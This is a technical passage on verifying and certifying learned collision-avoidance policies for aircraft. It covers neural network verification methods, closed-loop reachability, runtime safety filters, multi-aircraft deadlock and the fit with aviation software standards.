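Shared behaviour also weakens the limit of 5 accidents in 1,000 hours, which assumes that accidents happen separately. In a crowded circle, one bad turn can force others. If runs with accidents averaged five each, the 180 clean runs would be compatible with an accident rate five times as high. The limit of 1.7% per run would not change, because the simulator generates each run separately.

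Counting whole runs is therefore safer. A run with 30 aircraft contains about 8.3 aircraft-hours. If each failed run had one accident, showing that the policy meets a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about 360 million runs without a failure. The 10⁻⁵ limit for major failures would take about 36,000, which a simulator could easily complete, but the policy would qualify for that limit only with an independent safeguard.

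## Can a learned policy be proved safe mathematically?

Even 36,000 clean runs would cover only the situations that the simulator happened to produce. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a region, including inputs that no test has tried. If N is a neural network, X a region of inputs and Y the set of acceptable outputs, the statement to prove is:

N(x) is in Y for every x in X

For the arrival policy, X might contain every situation with one intruder 200 to 300 m ahead and slightly to the right, and Y every left turn of at least 2°. A program called a verifier looks for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lies outside Y. Finding one disproves the property, and showing that none exists proves it.

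### Bounding a network's output

Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take an invented network with one input, x, which lies between −1 and 1 and gives the direction of an intruder. Its output, y, is the size of a turn in degrees:

- h₁ = ReLU(x)
- h₂ = ReLU(−x)
- y = 4h₁ + 4h₂

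Suppose the property to prove is that the turn never exceeds 5°.

The simplest method, interval bounds, follows the range of each quantity through the network. h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 8. That range is too wide to prove the property, even though the property is true, because the calculation allows h₁ and h₂ to equal 1 at the same time, which can't happen for any x.

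Case-splitting removes such impossible combinations. If x is zero or positive, h₂ is 0 and y = 4x, which is at most 4. If x is negative, h₁ is 0 and y = −4x, which is also at most 4. The two cases cover every input, so the turn never exceeds 4° and the property holds.

The drawback is that a network with n ReLUs may require checking 2ⁿ cases, because each ReLU can be active (positive) or inactive (zero). For 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

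Linear bounds can avoid some of the splitting by placing each ReLU below a straight line instead of a fixed number. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ is at most (1 + x)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. Therefore:

y ≤ 4(1 + x)/2 + 4(1 − x)/2 = 4

This proves the property without splitting into cases, because the lines preserve the dependence of h₁ and h₂ on the same x. In larger networks the lines are less exact, so verifiers usually combine the methods by calculating linear bounds, splitting a ReLU into cases if the bounds are too loose, and calculating new bounds for each case.

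### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

Much of this research has used ACAS Xu, the table-based collision avoidance system for drones. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the original tables at hundreds of gigabytes. Even a much reduced table for turns takes more than 2 GB, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the tables in far less space.

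Compressing a table can introduce errors. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked an early prototype made up of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs. Each network used five numbers about the two aircraft to select either "clear of conflict" or one of four turns. Earlier specialised verifiers had handled only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

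Reluplex proved several properties of the prototype. For example, it showed that the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never "clear of conflict" if the intruder is close and on a collision course. It also proved that small changes to certain inputs don't change the advice.

Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way to solve systems of linear equations and inequalities. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows them to break the ReLU rule. It then repairs these violations one at a time, splitting a ReLU into two cases only when necessary. Many ReLUs never need splitting, so the search is usually much shorter than the worst case.

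The worst case still matters, because the 2017 paper also shows that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every problem of this kind quickly, and the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Particular networks may still be verified quickly, but success with one doesn't guarantee success with another of the same size.

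### What verifiers can do in 2026

The ACAS Xu networks are now a routine test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 186 questions about them, covering four properties for all 45 networks and six more for one network each. When researchers first tried these questions, the answers took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers answered all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The property held in 139 cases. In each of the other 47, a verifier found an input for which the network breaks the property.

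The competition has also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 main benchmarks, and the 2026 competition had 24. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with case-splitting and runs mainly on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main benchmarks, or 94%. The networks range in size from a few hundred parameters to 138 million.

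A network's size is a poor guide to how much a proof about it covers. Many questions about the large image networks concern slight changes to a single picture. An aircraft policy needs proofs over wide ranges of distance, direction and speed, which are harder because more ReLUs can switch between active and inactive. Verifiers still cannot settle some questions even about small changes. The organisers selected 60 such questions to cover a range of difficulty, including some that α,β-CROWN had previously failed to settle, and the best verifier settled 38.

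Verifiers can also be wrong, because they usually calculate with rounded numbers and, like other software, contain bugs. In 2026, eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and another leading verifier gave 94.

A certifying authority would therefore need evidence that a verifier's "yes" is correct. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that writes out its proofs for a separate program to check. For each case, the proof lists weights for the network's equations. The weighted sum of the equations must equal zero, but the known bounds might show, for example, that it can't exceed −1. That contradiction rules out a counterexample in that case. More than 99% of PICID's proofs passed the check. The one time PICID gave a wrong answer, the proof showed which steps might have caused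 it. The proofs don't yet cover the verifier's initial simplification of the problem, so that step needs separate checking.

### Why correct outputs do not guarantee a safe flight

A network can choose the right manoeuvre at every moment and still fail to keep two aircraft apart, for instance if the manoeuvre starts too late. Closed-loop verification therefore follows the aircraft and the network together over time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition for this kind of verification, which included a version of the vertical avoidance system VCAS.

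In that benchmark, the ownship starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and is descending towards its altitude. The altitude difference must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. The networks give new advice every second, and a pilot advised to climb is assumed to accelerate upwards at 8.1 to 10.7 feet per second squared. The table shows what happens from a starting difference of 129 feet if the network advises a climb immediately and the pilot accelerates at 9.4 feet per second squared, the middle of that range.

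| Time | Difference, initial descent of 22.5 ft/s | Difference, initial descent of 25.5 ft/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 129 ft | 129 ft |
| 1 s | 111 ft | 108 ft |
| 2 s | 103 ft | 97 ft |
| 3 s | 104 ft | 95 ft |
| 4 s | 114 ft | 102 ft |

With the faster descent, the property fails even though the advice was right from the start. In the competition, the verifier CORA likewise proved the property for the slower initial descents, 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second, and found violations at the faster ones, 25.5 and 28.5. With the weakest permitted pilot response, the property held only at 19.5.

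These violations are not near mid-air collisions, because the aircraft start 25 seconds from losing horizontal separation and still have at least 15 seconds left when the ten-second test ends. The benchmark shows that timing and pilot response matter, but it does not show that the networks would cause a collision.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, used closed-loop verification on the original ACAS Xu prototype and found encounters in which following the networks' advice led to a collision, even though the analysis assumed perfect sensors, immediate responses and an intruder flying straight. Proofs about single outputs of these networks, like those in 2017, had not ruled this out.

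### Following every possible flight

Verifiers such as CORA use a method called reachability analysis:

1. Start with a set that contains every possible initial state.
2. Bound the network's outputs for all the states in that set.
3. Use the equations of motion to calculate a new set that contains every possible next state.
4. Check the new set for unsafe states, then repeat from step 2.

If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the property holds for the whole period. If one does, the result is uncertain, because the sets also contain states that the system can't reach. These extra states tend to accumulate from one step to the next.

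One spacecraft docking benchmark, for example, used a network trained by reinforcement learning. Simulated flights looked stable for the full 40 seconds, but CORA's sets grew so large that it could neither prove nor disprove that the network met the speed limit. Across all the benchmarks, CORA proved 14 properties, disproved seven and left two undecided. One of the proofs covered a smaller range of starting states than the benchmark specified.

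The choice of training method can make verification much easier. In a robot navigation benchmark, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a network trained in the ordinary way, on single states, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of uncertain states. A developer who plans to seek a proof should therefore consider verification when choosing a training method.

The arrival simulations last up to about 2,640 one-second steps with 30 aircraft, much longer than any of these benchmarks. Following the sets for that long is unlikely to work if they can become too large within 40 seconds.

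A proof that uses an invariant does not have to follow each step. An invariant is a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that no single step under the policy can leave. If such a set exists, the aircraft stay safe for any length of time. Finding the set is harder than checking it, which requires only a one-step proof. The 2026 network verification competition included 12 questions of this type, for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three verifiers settled all of them, confirming six and disproving six.

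### Safety nets

Another approach is to find all of the network's mistakes in advance and override them. Christensen and colleagues did this in August 2026 for VCAS and its horizontal counterpart, HCAS, with a design called a safety net. They trained networks to reproduce the best advisory in each system's reference table. They then ran the networks on every state in the tables and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong. In operation, the system first checks the stored corrections for the current state and uses the network only if it finds none.

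| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| States checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored corrections (calculated) | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Size of the safety net | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |
| Size of a table with one byte per state (calculated) | 2.1 MiB | 35 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the reference table in every listed state by construction. This holds even if the network is badly trained, though it would then need more corrections. The guarantee does not rely on statistics or on bounds for the network's output, because the check covers every listed state.

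The space savings are less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their safety nets for HCAS and VCAS, which are simplified systems, with a table of at least 4 GiB for the full ACAS Xu. As the last row shows, an ordinary table of the best advisories for the same states would take less space than either safety net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that storing the corrections more compactly would shrink the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB, smaller than the ordinary table. They expect a safety net for the full ACAS Xu to be considerably larger than those for HCAS and VCAS.

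The guarantee also applies only at the listed states. A real aircraft is nearly always between them, so the system rounds its measurements to the nearest state. HCAS lists 41 directions from −180° to 180°. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9° apart, and rounding can change the intruder's direction by up to 4.5°. At a distance of 3 km, a 4.5° error shifts the intruder's position by about 240 m. For an earlier safety net, Damour and colleagues used verifiers to check whole regions instead of single states. According to Christensen and colleagues, that study covered 304,000 regions, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and a single time to closest approach.

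A safety net that agrees with the table will reproduce any errors in it, such as advice that starts a climb too late. A developer would still need to check the table itself with closed-loop verification or simulation.

This method can't be applied directly to the arrival policy, because the network learned from rewards and there is no reference table of correct turns to compare it with. Making a table for 25 aircraft is infeasible because their inputs have far too many combinations. A table for one intruder might be possible, with a billion entries if each of the nine inputs had ten values. But avoiding several intruders would then require combining the entries for each, and ACAS Xu's official method of doing so did worse than random turns in Roux and colleagues' simulations.

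### What makes the arrival policy harder to verify

The arrival policy's recurrent layers make even proofs about a single turn harder. Several verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, can handle recurrent networks, but none of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe contains one. An LSTM multiplies uncertain quantities together, and the products are harder to bound than the sums and ReLUs in the ACAS Xu networks. Errors in the bounds can also build up with each pass through a recurrent layer. With 24 other aircraft and three seconds of history, information from the farthest aircraft may go through 27 passes. If each pass made the bounds 20% wider, they would end up about 137 times as wide, and long before that they would allow any turn from full left to full right.

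The short memory also complicates the choice of inputs. Three seconds of observations for 25 aircraft contain 441 numbers, and most combinations are physically impossible. If the verifier treats each second separately, it will include histories in which an aircraft jumps hundreds of metres between seconds. A counterexample based on such a history would be meaningless, so the input region needs equations that link each second to the next.

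Continuous actions make the property harder to state. An ACAS Xu network selects one of five advisories, and a requirement can forbid one of them in a given region. The arrival network can often select from many safe turns, so a requirement has to set a range of turns or, better, a minimum distance after the turn.

Networks that steer continuously also often use smooth functions such as tanh, which can't be split into active and inactive cases. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) instead encloses each function between curves fitted to the range of inputs it receives. This gives tighter bounds on the output than general-purpose curves, but the method is for networks without recurrent loops.

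Adding aircraft makes all these difficulties worse. A proof for ten aircraft doesn't cover eleven, so a developer needs either a separate proof for each number or an argument that works for any number. If each aircraft has two position coordinates, a heading and a speed, then 25 aircraft have 100 state variables, not counting the memory. The largest systems in the 2026 closed-loop competition have 12 state variables.

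Every benchmark in that competition also has only one vehicle or machine under network control. Where a second vehicle appears, its movement doesn't depend on the first. In the VCAS benchmark, for example, the intruder flies a fixed path. Aircraft around a vertiport all react to one another. A verifier could assume that the other aircraft might make any possible turn, but in dense traffic no policy could be safe against all of those turns. A useful proof therefore has to account for how the other aircraft actually respond.

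It would be sensible to start by verifying the policy for two aircraft. Since 2026, the competition's format for stating properties has allowed a single property to involve several networks. A developer could use it to check whether two copies of the arrival policy, meeting head-on with any offset from 20 to 100 m, always turn in directions that increase the distance at which they pass. This would test whether both copies could make the same wrong turn. A proof would not show that 25 aircraft are safe, but a counterexample would reveal a fault that random simulation might miss.

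A policy can be proved safe for any number of aircraft when people design it with a proof in mind. Pallottino, Scordio and colleagues (2006), in *Probabilistic Verification of a Decentralized Policy for Conflict Resolution in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied vehicles that move at constant speed and have a limited turning rate, like those in the arrival study. Each vehicle reserves the circle it would follow in its tightest turn, with a margin for separation. It moves this circle only if the new position doesn't overlap another vehicle's circle. Otherwise it keeps turning and the circle stays where it is. Circles that start apart therefore never overlap, so the vehicles never collide, however many there are.

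It was harder to prove liveness, meaning that every vehicle reaches its destination. Pallottino and colleagues found a necessary condition on the destinations but could only conjecture that it was sufficient. They tested the conjecture with many random simulations, so they called the verification probabilistic. Even for a simple hand-written policy, they had a proof of safety but only statistical evidence of liveness.

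Proving safety with reserved circles also reduces how many aircraft the airspace can hold. Each simulated aircraft in the arrival study would need a circle with a radius of about 200 m (150 m for the turn and 50 m for half the required separation). By area alone, fewer than 16 such circles fit into the 800 m airspace, whereas the learned policy controlled about 25 aircraft there without a proof of safety.

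## Can a separate safety filter guarantee separation?

Reserved circles work because each aircraft always has a safe manoeuvre available, which is to keep turning. A safety filter applies the same idea to a policy that nobody has proved safe. It sits between the policy and the aircraft's controls, and checks each second whether the proposed turn would leave the aircraft with a safe manoeuvre. If not, it substitutes the nearest turn that would. Engineers then need to prove only that the filter is correct, and the filter is much simpler than the policy's neural network.

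### How close two aircraft must come

Choi and colleagues build their filter on a method called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. For two aircraft, the method finds the smallest distance between them over the whole future flight, assuming that both manoeuvre as well as possible:

V(s) = max over both aircraft's actions of [ min over time of their distance ]

Here s is the relative state of the two aircraft (their relative position, relative heading and two speeds), and V is the value function. If V is at least the required separation D, some pair of manoeuvres keeps the aircraft at least D apart for ever. These states form the safe set. Outside it, a loss of separation is inevitable, even if the aircraft are still far apart.

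V usually has to come from a numerical calculation, but it has a simple form for two aircraft that fly straight at each other at the same constant speed. Their best option is for both to turn left, or both right, as tightly as possible. If r is their turning radius and d their present distance, then:

V = √(4r² + d²) − 2r

The simulated aircraft in the arrival study have a turning radius of 149 m, so V is 125 m when they are 300 m apart and 100 m when they are 264 m apart. To stay the required 100 m apart, they must start turning before the distance between them falls below 264 m. In a head-on encounter, the 300 m gate check leaves them only 1.4 seconds to start turning.

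### The smallest sufficient correction

The filter could wait until the aircraft reach the edge of the safe set and then order the tightest possible turn. A barrier condition makes it act earlier and more gently. Let B = V − D be the remaining margin. The condition is:

(rate of change of B) + γB ≥ 0

γ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but the permitted rate falls as the margin does, so B never becomes negative.

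In the head-on example with γ = 0.5 per second, the margin at 350 m is 62 m, so it may shrink by up to 31 m per second. Flying straight shrinks it by only 20 m per second, so the filter does nothing. At 300 m, the margin may shrink by only 12 m per second, but flying straight would shrink it by 18 m per second. The filter then looks for the pair of turns that meets the condition with the smallest sum of squared changes to the turns the two policies proposed. If both proposed flying straight, each aircraft turns by about 1.6° per second, well below the maximum of 5° per second.

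In this cooperative version, each aircraft solves the same problem for both aircraft and carries out its own part of the solution. It therefore has to know what the other's policy proposed, either from a message or from a reliable guess. The aircraft also have to break ties in the same way, because in a head-on encounter both turning left works as well as both turning right.

Another version of the filter assumes that the intruder manoeuvres as dangerously as it can. A hostile intruder could mirror every move and stay directly in front of the ownship. In its tightest turn, the ownship advances by one turning radius (149 m) before it is flying at right angles to its original course, and the intruder advances just as far towards it. To keep 100 m between them, they have to start at least 2 × 149 + 100 = 398 m apart. This worst-case filter needs no messages and doesn't rely on the intruder to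 cooperate, but it has to act about five seconds earlier than the cooperative one.

### Why three aircraft break the guarantee

For two aircraft, the guarantee holds as long as the positions and the model of their motion are accurate. A third aircraft can invalidate it, because the turns needed to avoid two intruders may conflict. For example, avoiding one intruder might require the ownship to turn right by at least 2° per second, while avoiding the other requires it to turn left by at least 1° per second. No turn meets both requirements, even though either is easy to meet alone.

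Choi and colleagues give an example with three air taxis. Aircraft 1 flies east at 110 knots (57 m/s). Aircraft 2 is 1.3 km away, ahead and slightly to the left, and crosses its path at the same speed. Aircraft 3 is 1.4 km away, ahead and to the right, and flies west at 60 knots. Every pair is inside its safe set. When only aircraft 1 and 2 are present, their filters keep them apart, but when aircraft 3 is also present, separation is lost even though all three manoeuvre to avoid it.

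Researchers use the term "leaky corner" for such a region, where each pair of aircraft is safe but the group is not. It could be detected with a value function for all three aircraft. For a pair of air taxis, the relative state has five variables, and the calculation took less than an hour on one graphics processor. Three aircraft need nine variables, which means about 6 million times as many points on a grid with 50 points per variable.

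Chen, Shih and Tomlin (2016), in *Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming*, showed how to guarantee safety for exactly three vehicles without that calculation. Vehicle 1 avoids vehicle 2, vehicle 2 avoids vehicle 3, and vehicle 3 avoids vehicle 1. Under the worst-case value function, one vehicle can keep a pair apart whatever the other does, so three vehicles can keep all three pairs apart. The proof requires each vehicle to start far enough from the one it has to avoid. This condition is stricter than in the air taxi example, where the pairs were known to be safe only if both aircraft cooperated.

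Each vehicle can be sure of avoiding only one other, so the guarantee cannot cover every pair once there are four vehicles. Four vehicles form six pairs, which leaves two uncovered. Twenty-five aircraft form 300 pairs, of which at most 25 would be covered.

A simpler rule, under which each vehicle avoids its most urgent neighbour, can fail even with three vehicles. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulations, vehicles 1 and 3 both turned to avoid each other, which was more than that pair needed. Meanwhile, vehicles 2 and 3 drew closer and then began avoiding each other, which let vehicles 1 and 3 close in again. The cycle continued until the vehicles were too close. *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025) uses an auction to divide the avoidance work, so that each vehicle has fewer constraints to satisfy at once.

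### Training the policy to avoid crowds

Choi and colleagues train the policy to avoid meeting several intruders at once, because their filter is dependable with only one. They define a conflict range, beyond which even a hostile intruder could not force a loss of separation. During training, they penalise an aircraft only when more than one other aircraft is inside this range. The penalty grows as the others get closer and approach faster.

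In flight, the policy proposes an action. A priority rule then picks the intruder with the smallest margin B, and the filter corrects the action for that intruder only.

Choi and colleagues prove that an aircraft (the ownship) can stay separated from all the others forever under two conditions. First, the ownship and each other aircraft must be able to stay separated if both cooperate. Second, at most one intruder may be near enough to endanger the ownship if hostile. The ownship and that intruder cooperate to avoid each other, while every other aircraft can keep clear of the ownship whatever the ownship does.

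The proof covers only distances to the ownship. Two of the other aircraft might have to turn into each other's path to avoid the ownship. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and rely on the trained policy to reduce such conflicts. The proposition also shows only that safe actions exist, not that the priority rule will select them. That rule resembles the one that failed with three vehicles in 2016. A training penalty also does not ensure that at most one intruder is in range at any time.

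The published conflict range also looks too short. It is 4,600 feet (1,402 m) for a required separation of 2,200 feet (671 m), almost exactly what the head-on formula gives for two cooperating air taxis at 110 knots. But conflict range is defined for a hostile intruder. If the intruder mirrored the ownship's turning and braking, the aircraft would need to start at least 1,690 m apart.

Traffic around the vertiport would rarely meet the conditions of the proof. With a conflict range of 398 m, each of 25 aircraft spaced evenly around a ring of 600 m radius has four others in range. At most nine evenly spaced aircraft could circle there without being in range of each other.

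Choi and colleagues tested three policies in 25 simulated runs of each air taxi scenario, with a required separation of 1,500 feet (457 m). The policies differed in whether training included the filter and the penalty for crowding.

| Scenario | Training | Average travel time | Data with aircraft too close | Data with several aircraft in conflict range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight aircraft merging | Neither | 676 s | 0.055% | 2.4% |
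| Eight aircraft merging | Filter only | 618 s | 0.042% | 5.5% |
| Eight aircraft merging | Filter and penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 3.2% |
| Sixteen aircraft, crossing corridors | Neither | 987 s | 0.058% | 2.1% |
| Sixteen aircraft, crossing corridors | Filter only | 781 s | 0.129% | 3.8% |
| Sixteen aircraft, crossing corridors | Filter and penalty | 661 s | 0.056% | 1.6% |

The full method was the fastest in both scenarios, but it barely changed separation in the crossing scenario. The share of data with aircraft too close never fell to zero, so the filter did not guarantee separation in practice.

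The full method was also faster in test flights with three small drones, which finished in 12.95 seconds. With a policy trained without the filter but flown with it, they took 25.29 seconds, because the filter kept one drone away from its first waypoint while the others passed, and that drone had to go round again.

### Filtering when positions are wrong

A filter that receives false positions can approve a dangerous turn. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) tests two remedies for degraded satellite navigation. Each simulation run has about 65 delivery drones, which follow fixed routes and change only their speed. The learned policy was trained with accurate positions. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs when two drones are less than 100 m apart. The required separation is also 100 m, so the NMAC rate and the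 loss-of-separation rate are the same.

At full degradation, positions are wrong by up to 60 m along each axis and speeds by up to 2 m/s, always in the way that best hides the danger. These errors persist, whereas those in the earlier study of training against false positions changed at random each second.

Both remedies begin by finding the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the data. They shift the estimated positions of each pair of aircraft towards each other by the assumed error and increase the pair's closing speed. If the assumed error is 70% of the maximum, they shift each aircraft by 42 m along an axis, so the two appear up to 84 m closer.

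The action filter checks the policy's choice against this picture with a hand-written barrier:

h = d² − D² + α (r · w)

Here d is the distance between the aircraft, D is 100 m, r is their relative position and w their relative velocity. The last term is negative when the aircraft are getting closer, and α sets its weight. After one second, h must be at least 80% of its current value. The drone can slow down, hold its speed or speed up, and the filter picks, from the options that meet this condition, the one nearest to the policy's choice.

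The observation filter gives the policy the dangerous picture as if it were the real one, and does not override the policy's choice. The table gives the mean number of NMACs per run over 100 runs, with an assumed error of 70%.

| Actual degradation | No filter | Observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 75% | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.08 |

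The observation filter reduced NMACs from 0.24 to 0.02 per run, averaged over the degradation levels. With accurate navigation it seems to have increased them, from two to eight, but with so few events chance may explain part of the increase. The action filter brought no measurable improvement at any level.

The two filters also differ in how much they interfere. The action filter changed relatively few decisions with an assumed error of up to 70%. At 100%, it changed nearly all of them when the real degradation was low, and separation still did not improve. Zongo and Wei did not measure the delay from either filter, but they expect the observation filter to make drones slow down earlier and more often, which would lengthen flights.

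They attribute the action filter's failure to its one-second horizon. The policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over many seconds, and a filter that checks only the next second can interrupt them. But NMACs continued even though the filter almost always found an option that met its condition, so meeting the condition did not guarantee separation in this simulation. One likely reason is that the filter predicts only the ownship's change of speed, while the intruder can change speed too.

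Zongo and Wei point out that only an action filter can offer a formal guarantee that does not depend on the policy. The observation filter worked much better, but it relies entirely on how the network responds to the altered observations. In a crowded circle, it could also make the policy react to conflicts that do not exist, because aircraft 150 m apart that appear up to 84 m closer may seem to be only 66 m apart.

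### Gridlock

A filter can keep aircraft apart by preventing them from reaching their destinations, which is safety without liveness. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, proved that robots with barrier filters can come to a standstill before they reach their goals. Each robot's controller pushes it towards its goal, and the barrier constraints push back equally hard. The robots therefore stop at the edge of the safe set, where one more step forward would break the separation rule, as *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) also explains.

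An air taxi in wing-borne flight can't stop, so gridlocked vehicles keep flying without getting closer to their targets. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulations with eight constant-speed vehicles, two that used the most-urgent-neighbour rule alternated between avoiding each other and turning back towards their targets, moving farther away the whole time.

The same could happen at a vertiport. To pass between two others while staying 100 m from each, an aircraft needs a gap of at least 200 m, but a ring of 25 aircraft leaves gaps of only 150 m. If an aircraft outside the ring received the landing signal, the filter would block it until the others made room, and the pad would stay empty in the meantime.

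Making room requires some aircraft to give way. Grover and colleagues developed a decentralised procedure for resolving deadlocks and demonstrated it in simulations of two and three robots. In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) instead build the yielding into the filter. A matrix sets how much each robot gives way to each of the others, and they derive conditions on the matrix and on the robots' normal controller that rule out deadlock. Their filter sometimes has to relax its barrier condition, partly because the robots' braking is limited. A larger safety margin makes up for this but leaves less room for traffic.

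### Policies that come to depend on the filter

A policy trained without a filter may keep proposing actions that the filter has to correct, which makes the motion jerky. Training with the filter avoids this but can make the policy depend on it. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) measured the effect with a simulated drone that had to follow a figure of eight extending slightly beyond its permitted area. In some versions, training subtracted a penalty from the reward, proportional to the square of each correction. The best possible return was 250.

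| Training | Return with the filter | Return after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 200 | 222 |
| With the filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| With the filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| With the filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

The policy with a penalty weight of 1 performed best with the filter, but its performance collapsed when the filter was removed. Without the filter, a larger weight preserved the average return, but every policy still broke some limits.

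This matters for a safety argument in which the policy and the filter count as two layers of protection. If the policy relies on the filter, a failure of the filter removes both layers. This reliance might also explain why, in Choi and colleagues' crossing scenario, training with the filter but no penalty more than doubled the share of data in which aircraft were too close.

Penalising corrections can reduce the number of waypoints that drones reach. In simulations with six drones, such a penalty reduced the share of data with several drones in conflict range to 6.9%, compared with 15.1% for Choi and colleagues' own penalty. But the drones reached an average of 1.74 of their three waypoints, compared with 2.42 under Choi and colleagues' penalty.

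*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy can still learn the best safe behaviour while a filter corrects its actions. However, *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) says that using the same filter in training and in operation is critical to its method. An operator that updates the filter might therefore have to retrain or at least retest the policy, even if the proof of the filter still holds.

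### Learned barriers

Neural networks can approximate a value function without a grid, which makes larger problems manageable. But a single approximation error at the edge of the safe set can let an aircraft leave it. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) restores the guarantee by verifying the network. A verifier searches for states where the network is wrong, training corrects them, and the cycle repeats until none remain.

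This again raises the difficulties of verifying a neural network. Yang and colleagues report that checking a fairly small network for a system with four state variables can take more than two hours, and a pair of air taxis has five. Training on the errors also tends to shrink the safe set, sometimes until nothing is left. Their method reduces both problems and produced verified networks for all nine of their test tasks. However, even with a network verified for two aircraft, the safe set would still have corners where aircraft could leave it when a third arrived.

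Unverified barriers can fail when traffic grows. Choi and colleagues simulated small drones to compare their filter with DG-PPO, which learns its barrier during training. After training with four drones, DG-PPO let them get too close in only 0.04% of the data. With eight drones, the share rose to 9.1%, compared with 8.8% for a hand-designed barrier that ignores acceleration limits and zero for Choi and colleagues' filter.

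*A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues, 2026) defines a barrier in seconds instead of metres. The barrier is based on the shortest time in which an intruder could reach the ownship if the ownship flew straight on and the intruder pursued it as hard as possible. Calculating this time exactly is too slow in flight, so a neural network estimates it. In simulations, aircraft made up to twice as much progress as with a distance-based barrier, at half the collision rate. Collisions still happened, and a proof based on the exact time would not cover a network that only estimates it.

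### A fallback manoeuvre instead of a value function

A filter does not have to consider every possible manoeuvre. It can follow a single fallback manoeuvre into the future and check that this one stays safe. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested such a filter on a modified F-16 fighter in September 2024. The fallback was a level 180° turn. At each moment, the filter simulates the fallback, finds its smallest safety margin h, and mixes the pilot's command with it:

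command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × fallback, where λ = exp(−β × max(0, h))

β sets how early the filter begins to act. Far from a limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. At the limit, λ is 1 and the fallback takes over.

The filter had to enforce limits on g-force, altitude and position while the pilot tried to break them. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes, although the measured g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft responded slightly late. The tests show that such a filter can run on a full-size winged aircraft, but none involved keeping clear of other traffic.

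For arrivals, the reserved circles of Pallottino and colleagues could provide the fallback. The filter would accept the learned policy's turn only if the aircraft could still fly its tightest circle afterwards without overlapping another aircraft's circle. The design would have to prevent two aircraft from reserving the same space in the same second, but the filter would not need information about the other aircraft's intentions. Leaky corners would not arise, because a safe circle is safe from every aircraft at once. Reserving the circles would again reduce capacity, and the pre-arrival service would have to keep aircraft that don't fit waiting elsewhere.

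## What do aviation regulators and standards bodies accept today?

A filter built on reserved circles is conventional software, so a developer could certify it with methods that authorities already accept. The learned policy is harder to certify. The first industry standard for machine learning in aviation is still a draft, and both it and EASA's proposed rules exclude reinforcement learning.

### Why the existing software standard does not fit

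Developers of airborne software normally follow DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011. They break each system requirement into detailed software requirements, write code for each one, and record the links in both directions. A reviewer can use these links to look up the requirement behind a line of code, and the developer has to justify or remove any line that has none.

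The nearest-first landing rule would pass this kind of review because its requirement is that the closest aircraft lands next, and a few lines of code compare the distances. The network's turns would not pass, because even the small ACAS Xu prototypes each contain about 13,000 learned numbers, and no single one makes the aircraft turn away from traffic on its right. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the draft standard, makes the same point, that people can't directly understand a learned model's design or trace its details to the functions the aircraft needs.

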